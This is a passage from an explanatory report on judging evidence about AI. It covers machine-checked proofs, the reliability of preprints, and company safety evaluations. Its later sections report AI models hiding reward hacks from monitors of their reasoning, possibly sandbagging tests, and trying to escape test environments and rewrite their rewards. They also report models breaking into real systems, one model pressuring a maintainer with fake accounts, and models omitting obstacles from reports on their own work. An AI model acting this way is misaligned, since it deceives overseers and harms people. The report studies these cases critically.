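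### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a faster alternative in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, using basic logical axioms. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

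On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Volunteers had run the code through several independent checkers, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*.

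Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem implies that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that both proofs came with Lean versions. Understanding such results could still take years, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report on Aaronson's post.

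Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people have to confirm that this is the statement they care about. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project on a theorem from quantum computing, the team and one of the original mathematical paper's authors checked every definition behind the formal statement for weakened conclusions or hidden assumptions. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) also separated human review of the statements from machine checking of the proofs. This review takes far less work than reading everything, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

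OpenAI's proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists needed a lot of this human work. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. OpenAI's model produced a written proof on 9 September 2026, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post. Five outside experts convened by OpenAI said they were satisfied on 10 November, about two weeks after the public announcement. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

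The committee reached its verdict nine weeks after the proof was written, less than half the time NeurIPS needs to decide on a nine-page paper. But Lean doesn't check whether a proof credits the work it draws on. This proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s, Mint reports. OpenAI left it to its outside groups of experts to credit earlier researchers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

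There is also still a dispute over whether the theorem counts as part of the Millennium Prize problem, as OpenAI says it does. The problem's official description does not accept a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the same blog, argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form. Running the code again won't settle the dispute, because the objection is to how OpenAI describes the result.

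A Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper published with it. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. It would therefore be wrong to cite the written argument as machine-checked, even though the theorem holds.

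### Why this does not work for claims about risk

According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in South Africa, attributes the Yang–Mills result to the nature of the problem, which had a fixed target, clear criteria and an answer that a computer could verify line by line. Claims about AI risk rarely have any of these features.

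Suppose a company says its model is unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon. To check this claim the way they check a theorem, experts would first have to agree on who counts as a novice, how much help is too much, and how low the probability must be. The last two depend partly on how much risk a society will accept, so experts can't settle them by checking definitions.

The evidence from a test is also incomplete, because it covers only a sample of what a model might do, whereas a Lean file contains the whole argument of a proof. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 1,000 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million similar attempts by users would produce about 3,000 successes. Even this calculation assumes that users behave like the testers and that the model behaves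 the same way in a test as in real use. Unlike a correct theorem, a risk estimate can also go out of date when somebody gives the model a new tool or finds a way round its safeguards.

Some claims about what AI can do are nearly as easy to check as proofs. Outsiders could not have tested the model behind the Yang–Mills result, which was unreleased, but the published code was enough to confirm the proof. Outsiders can also check the flaws that AI found in OpenBSD and other open-source software without access to the model. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a safety claim is usually that a model will not do something, or will do it only rarely, and no single result can prove that.

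## How far preprints can be trusted

A preprint reaches readers months before peer review is finished, and some preprints are never sent for review. arXiv, which hosts most AI preprints, checks submissions much less thoroughly than peer reviewers do, and a surge of papers written with AI is straining those checks.

### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the fields they cover. Before a paper goes public, they look at whether it fits its category, meets basic scholarly standards and contains original research of interest to others. They can decline a paper that looks plagiarised or falsified. They don't repeat the calculations or audit the data, and they send authors no comments. Once a paper is public it stays on the record, though arXiv can mark it as withdrawn if it breaks the rules.

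*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. These submissions led to nearly 9,000 support requests. The Insider reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

arXiv has responded by tightening its rules. Since October 2025 its computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. Hundreds of review articles had been arriving each month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", in arXiv's words quoted by 404 Media. Such papers were never officially among the types arXiv accepts, The Decoder notes, so arXiv does not regard this as a new rule. It still has a cost for assessment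 bodies. The UN panel cites a 2024 arXiv survey of benchmark contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. A survey like that would now have to wait for peer review before arXiv took it.

In January 2026, to reduce fraudulent submissions, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Until then, an email address at a university or similar institution had been enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

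In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written text without checking it. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. The evidence must be beyond dispute, such as invented references. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich of arXiv gave the example of a chatbot's instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers" left in a paper. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that get through, according to CERN Courier. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

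Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has temporarily limited each author to submitting two papers a month while it improves its moderation. A joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it, so co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns uploading.

Apart from the endorsement rule, these changes are aimed mainly at volume and carelessness. If an endorsed author who posts one paper a year submitted a fabricated study with real references, a moderator could not easily see that it broke any of the rules.

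### Preprints in the UN panel's report

The reference list in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows how much one assessment uses such papers. The table counts all 386 entries, including repeats, in the form the panel cites.

| Type of source | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journal and conference papers | 156 | 40% |
| Governments and international bodies | 70 | 18% |
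| Preprints and working papers | 68 | 18% |
| Non-profits, institutes and universities | 50 | 13% |
| Company pages | 16 | 4% |
| Books and law reviews | 12 | 3% |
| News and magazines | 10 | 3% |
| Consultancies, banks and vendors | 4 | 1% |

Of the 68 preprints and working papers, 45 are on arXiv. About 45 entries in the whole list are duplicates, so the panel used roughly 340 separate works. A handful of borderline entries, such as workshop papers, could be counted in a different row.

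The count slightly understates how much of the material has passed peer review. For example, a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues on the abilities of large models counts as a preprint because the panel cites the arXiv version, although a journal published it the same year.

One study is in two rows because the panel cites both versions. Bastani and colleagues released it in 2024 as a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning: Evidence from high school mathematics*. The newer title is more cautious, since it limits the claim to AI without guardrails and names the one school subject studied. Someone who knew only the working paper's title could easily have applied the finding too widely.

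### Preprints compared with their published versions

During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors and governments used preprints on an unprecedented scale, and several teams later checked how much the papers changed before journals published them. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared about 180 biomedical preprints with their journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in a definite way in 17.2 per cent of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2 per cent of the others. Most of these changes adjusted the strength or detail of a conclusion but not its substance.

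In *Consistency of covid-19 trial preprints with published reports* (2022), Zeraatkar and colleagues looked at 356 trials of COVID-19 drugs. Of these, 74 had appeared first as a preprint and then in a journal, and they found few important differences in methods or results between the two versions.

Both comparisons leave out preprints that no journal had published. The preprints compared in the first study had all appeared in journals by the end of April 2020, within months of the pandemic's start, so they were probably papers that reviewers found easy to accept. In the second, another 101 trials existed only as preprints, so the comparison covered 42 per cent of the trials with a preprint. Some of those 101 were too recent to have been published. Others may have failed peer review or never been submitted.

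Studies that compare preprints with their published versions miss faulty preprints that no journal published. One such preprint, posted on the server Research Square in November 2020, described an Egyptian trial of the drug ivermectin. It reported a large fall in deaths, and at least two pooled analyses of ivermectin included it. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found copied text and then serious faults in the data, including patients who had apparently died before the trial began. Research Square withdrew the preprint in July 2021.

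A smaller share of preprints goes unpublished in computer science, but it is still large enough to matter. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) traced computer science preprints posted to arXiv from 2008 to 2017. It found that 66 per cent later appeared in a journal or conference under the same title and 11 per cent under a different one, which leaves 23 per cent unpublished. Suppose that 7 per cent of the published preprints had a conclusion that needed changing, as in the non-COVID papers above, and that half of the unpublished ones did. The published preprints would then add about 5 percentage points to the overall rate (0.77 × 0.07) and the unpublished ones more than 11 (0.23 × 0.5). Half is only a guess, and many sound papers stay unpublished because their authors move on. But if the true share is anywhere near half, most of the unreliable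 preprints would fall outside these comparisons.

The comparisons also measure changes between versions, not errors. If peer reviewers miss a mistake, it appears in both versions and the comparison doesn't detect it. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of the drug hydroxychloroquine based on hospital records that nobody outside one small company had seen. It retracted the study 13 days later, after the company refused to let auditors examine the records.

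### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* and posted it on arXiv the next month. It described a trial at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to 1,018 scientists in a random order. Those who had the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, the weakest third gained little, and 82 per cent of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

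If true, the study would have been some of the best evidence on how AI affects research. Most earlier experiments measured short tasks such as writing a memo, whereas this one seemed to follow real scientists for months, with random assignment, from ideas to products. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it in *The Wall Street Journal*. *Nature* covered it as news, and other researchers were soon citing it. It had also been submitted to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal.

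In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research contacted Acemoglu and Autor. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. They could not answer his questions and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked the journal and arXiv to withdraw the paper, and arXiv later did so. MIT cited student privacy and did not say what the review had found, so there is still no detailed public account of what was wrong.

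The paper circulated for about six months. Economists read it closely, but suspicion arose from knowledge of materials science and of the companies that do it. An economist could judge the trial's design and statistics, and both looked excellent. Peer reviewers at an economics journal might well have made the same mistake, because they would also have started from the data as the author described them.

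The UN panel's report, which came out more than a year after MIT's warning, does not cite the study. An assessment body that stopped adding papers to its review in early 2025 would have had no public reason to leave the study out.

### Apple's paper on reasoning models

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues). They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on easy versions. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain point. As reasoning models approached that point, they began to write shorter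 chains of reasoning, although they had room for more.

Many commentators took this as evidence that AI models don't really reason. Critics answered within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the first widely shared reply, listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It argued that the models had run out of space to write out their answers. It also pointed out that the researchers had marked the models as failing some versions of the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to share a small boat, that had no solution. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

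Lack of space seems to explain only some of the Hanoi results. A puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the researchers asked for the full list. The models had up to about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which they read and write. If each move takes roughly 10 tokens, 12 discs (4,095 moves) need about 41,000 tokens, while 13 discs (8,191 moves) need about 82,000, which is over the limit. The chain of reasoning uses the same allowance, so the models run out of space with somewhat fewer discs than this suggests. But some of the models were already failing at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves.

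In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish team, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reran the puzzles and reached a similar conclusion. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time so that space was no longer a problem, but the models still began to fail at about eight discs. When the team used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models handled cases with more than 100 pairs. The earlier result for River Crossing, one of the four puzzles, was therefore badly misleading, but part of the Hanoi result held up.

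NeurIPS accepted the Apple paper later in 2025, but knowing that it had passed peer review would not have helped a reader much with this dispute. Published replies had pointed out the unsolvable puzzles months before the conference. Someone writing an assessment in the summer of 2025 would have learned more by reading the paper alongside its critics than by waiting for the conference's decision.

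### A preprint that held up

In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues posted *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported a result that surprised most specialists. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it praised the idea of AI ruling over humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave harmful answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class, so flawed code alone was not enough to produce the effect.

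The researchers released their training data, so other groups could start work at once. By June Turner, Soligo and colleagues had produced the effect in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used different data, including bad medical advice, and got harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced the effect that month. Several teams had therefore confirmed the main finding before *Nature* published the original study in January 2026. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models, so the 20 per cent figure is much less general than the main finding.

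### Signs of reliability

These cases differ most clearly in how much of the evidence readers could see. Betley and colleagues published their data. Apple's researchers printed the rules of their puzzles and the instructions they gave the models, which was enough for critics to find the impossible puzzles. The materials study released no data and did not name the company, so doubtful readers had nothing to test. Companies often have good reasons to keep records private, and a confidential source doesn't prove fraud, but readers then have to rely on one person's word.

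Researchers who register a study, by publishing their plan before they see the results, can't easily choose the most flattering outcome afterwards. Britain's RECOVERY trial registered its plan before reporting, in a June 2020 preprint, that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. A journal published the result within a month. In September a pooled analysis of seven trials also found that steroids saved lives, though RECOVERY supplied more than half of the statistical weight. Registration is much rarer in AI research, where a team can try many prompts and models in an afternoon and report only the ones that worked.

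Replication by another team, especially with different data or models, is the best sign that a preprint can be trusted, but it takes months and few people repeat unexciting results. Critics who sign their names and make specific objections help sooner. Anyone can check the claim that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six pairs and a boat for three, but not a general complaint that a paper is hype. Even a good objection may appear in a reply that has other errors, as Lawsen's did.

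Reputation was a poor guide. The materials study came from MIT, had famous admirers and was covered in *Nature*, and the Apple paper came from a leading company. A handful of well-known cases can't show how reliable each sign is. A study with released data can still be wrong, but the data lets other people find the mistake.

### Excluding preprints or grading them

Some reviewers avoid the problem by leaving preprints out. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023. They added 117 papers by following citations to and from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 papers in total. They acknowledge that AI safety research often appears first on arXiv, and that they may have missed important papers there and at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They also left out online forums where parts of the field develop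 many of their ideas.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad subject, close to traditional engineering, and that public debate links it too narrowly with threats to human survival. The largest group of papers in their sample dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. But researchers who worry about such behaviour often publish on arXiv and in the forums, so excluding those sources made the sample more likely to support the conclusion. The review is good evidence about what journals and conferences had published by late 2023, but much weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

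The same rule would have removed 68 entries from the UN panel's list, including both of the panel's main studies of AI and jobs, and the preprint behind its warning that models may recognise tests.

Software-engineering researchers have tried grading their sources. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, sorts 67 sources on AI coding tools into four tiers and gives a rule for using each:

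| Tier | Sources | How the review uses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Peer-reviewed papers | 29 | Main evidence |
| 2. Preprints that disclose their full method | 18 | Provisional evidence, with a warning |
| 3. Structured industry reports | 12 | Supplementary evidence, with any conflict of interest noted |
| 4. Blogs, vendor documents and similar | 8 | Evidence of what practitioners say, not of established facts |

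Excluding everything below the first tier would have removed 38 of Farrag's 67 sources, including some of the most important findings. One is a randomised trial by METR that Farrag calls the most rigorous study in the literature. Because it had not been peer reviewed, it ranks below every peer-reviewed paper, however weak. The tiers grade studies by where they appeared, so readers still have to judge their quality.

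*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) partly corrects for this. It grades METR's trial as highly as peer-reviewed work, because its top grade includes independent research reports. But that grade also includes newspapers and magazines, while preprints are one grade lower. On this scale, *The Wall Street Journal*'s article about the materials study would have ranked above the study itself, although the newspaper had no other evidence for the results.

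Another of Michels and colleagues' rules would have worked better. They do not rest an important factual claim on one source that has not been peer reviewed unless they tell the reader whether anything else supports it. Under that rule, a review in early 2025 could have cited the materials study, but only with a note that nobody had confirmed the result. A similar note for *Emergent Misalignment* could have been removed within months.

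Grading takes time and judgement. Farrag's review had no second team to check its choices, and a panel with three months to write could hardly investigate all 386 references. Investigating the few preprints that support a main finding would be enough. The UN panel's figure for young American workers comes from a working paper based on a payroll company's private records, which other researchers cannot simply download. A government would learn more from a sentence that said this, and named any study that had found the same with other data, than from the words "working paper" in a reference list.

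## What company evaluations can and cannot establish

When a company evaluates its own AI model, the people who report the results also built the model and hope to sell it. They choose the tests, run them, decide how bad a result must be before it matters, and write the system card. In October 2026, for example, Google published a 217-page safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, along with a 14-page summary. The full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

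### From test design to system card

Small choices in test design can change a result. In advice on safety testing published in November 2026, Anthropic warned that scores may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, also reports Anthropic's example of a badly chosen measure. If testers count how often a model refuses questions about suicide, a model that refuses every one gets a perfect score, although it fails people who need help. A company can benefit from such choices without cheating if it keeps using the tests on which its models do well.

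Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They try different instructions, supply software tools and let the model use more computing power. If they make too little effort, a dangerous model can look safe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic tested whether the model of that name could space out harmful actions strategically, but described it as "under-elicited" and had limited confidence in the result. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

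Next, the company compares the results with thresholds from its own safety framework. Crossing a threshold may mean adding expensive safeguards or delaying a release, but the company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risks from the company's models and also announced updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but revisions make its reports harder to compare.

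Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of the company's thresholds, including those for helping with cyberattacks and for evading human oversight. It added safeguards in response, but avoided saying that the model had crossed the thresholds. Readers can't tell from this cautious wording how close the model was. Companies also increasingly weigh many results together instead of applying a fixed pass mark. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi argues that this works only where the people in charge take the purpose of the rules seriously.

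The company's interest can also affect how it presents correct figures. Zvi found that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Some omissions protect the public, since full details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Others protect trade secrets, which is why Google describes its safeguards only vaguely. But the omitted information may be the main evidence for a claim. Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier Claude models by more than the previous trend predicted, which raised the question of whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. According to Zvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, its most direct evidence, interviews with those researchers,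 was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail, but other readers have to take the claim on trust.

Even a full and accurate system card gives little evidence of whether the company acts on what it finds. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. Zvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson was criticizing the companies' culture, which he thought new rules alone would not fix.

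### Why assessors use company evidence

Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered an unreleased model, called only "Model 2", that the company was using internally. Even after a release, only the company has the training records, the logs of internal use and the full count of failed attempts. Assessors who excluded company evidence could therefore establish little about the newest systems.

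*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI testing and safety, offers a sensible way to use company evaluations. It keeps system cards and similar documents in a separate group. It accepts that a system card may be authoritative on the procedure a company says it followed, but does not treat the card as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. For each source, it distinguishes what was measured, what the source's authors inferred, and what the review uses the source to support.

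Some disclosures are more believable because they run against the company's interest. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, reported that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI adjusted the models in response. The card also reported that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

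Anthropic has made similar admissions. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. It also disclosed that more than 10 per cent of its training environments had faults, including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. To see what harm this might do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack internal systems and rewrite its own reward function. It had shown no comparable behaviour before this training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*.

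An alarming disclosure can still serve a company's interest, because calling a model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* The friend thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. Disclosures of faulty training environments are much harder to explain as advertising.

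### Google's hidden shortcuts

Google's October report includes an admission that no outsider could have made. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning itself. The model was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the wider safety work, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

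| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126 (126 × 0.364). Silent hacking would therefore have increased about fourfold, while anyone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

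Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. References to hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. But the signs of hacking are indirect, and one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that grading had put pressure on its models' written reasoning.

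Reported alone, the 61 per cent fall would have been true and reassuring. When a company reports in a system card that some bad behaviour has declined, assessors should therefore check whether it measured what the model did or only what the model wrote.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can compare its views before and after Anthropic responded.

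Anthropic made a longer argument about misalignment in its August report. It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally would very likely have been noticed. It also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm. It therefore concluded that the risk was low.

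METR gave its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

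A government that read only the two conclusions would miss an important disagreement about why the risk is low. If training has made the models trustworthy, the risk might stay low as they improve, but if the models simply lack ability, each new release weakens the case for reassurance.

The review also shows how redactions can mislead. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public version alone would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

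Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, although the review was critical, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change after Anthropic commented on the draft. But a veto makes any set of published reviews harder to interpret, because readers may never hear of the ones a company blocked.

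METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

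Reviews of one company's report can't easily show whether its competitors do better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt to assess several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risk that companies could lose control of the AI agents they use internally.

### Independent tests of Mythos

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

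This distinction affects how to read the UN panel's examples. The old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg show that Mythos could find bugs people and automated tools had missed, but not how much better it was at this than earlier models, which might have found similar bugs given as much time and computing power. The attacks on Linux are closer to the kind of ability Ho thought had clearly improved.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. One was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take human experts around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Its performance was still improving when it reached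 the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, so the test may have underestimated the model.

A later version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to a later article in The Decoder. Ten attempts are too few to show a reliable difference between the versions on the first task. If both were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

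The security firm XBOW also tested Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55 per cent fewer when it could read the source code. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws as well, at least on XBOW's tests.

These results make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's claims as marketing. But the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and the model faced no consequences for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. The tests show that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network, but not whether it could break into a well-defended one, a limit that the most dramatic examples leave out.

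### Two accounts of one incident

Tests can cause incidents that need investigating. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet after telling them they were in a simulation. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access.

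Preparing files for METR's outside review led staff to notice the missing set in August, before the reviewers had read anything. The set contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In a letter to Congress, it described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A critic quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says it later retreated from that position. By 31 August Anthropic was also pointing to the models' behaviour, saying they had sometimes explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their goals.

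In a separate incident in July, the AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It reported the incident on 4 August, and both organisations published fuller accounts in October.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario to try to find the cause. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common, as it should have if the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

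Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It noted that the model had internet access and that its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The incident therefore shows what the model can do in those conditions, but not how often customers would see such behaviour.

Neither organisation was a neutral observer. Anthropic had trained the model and so had a reason to stress the test conditions, while the institute had run the test that let the model reach real people and so had a reason to stress the model's behaviour. Anthropic also described the behaviour as serious, which is significant because doing so was against its interest. The replays are stronger evidence than either organisation's description, because they tested an explanation that would have partly excused the model.

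### The Safety Report's asterisk

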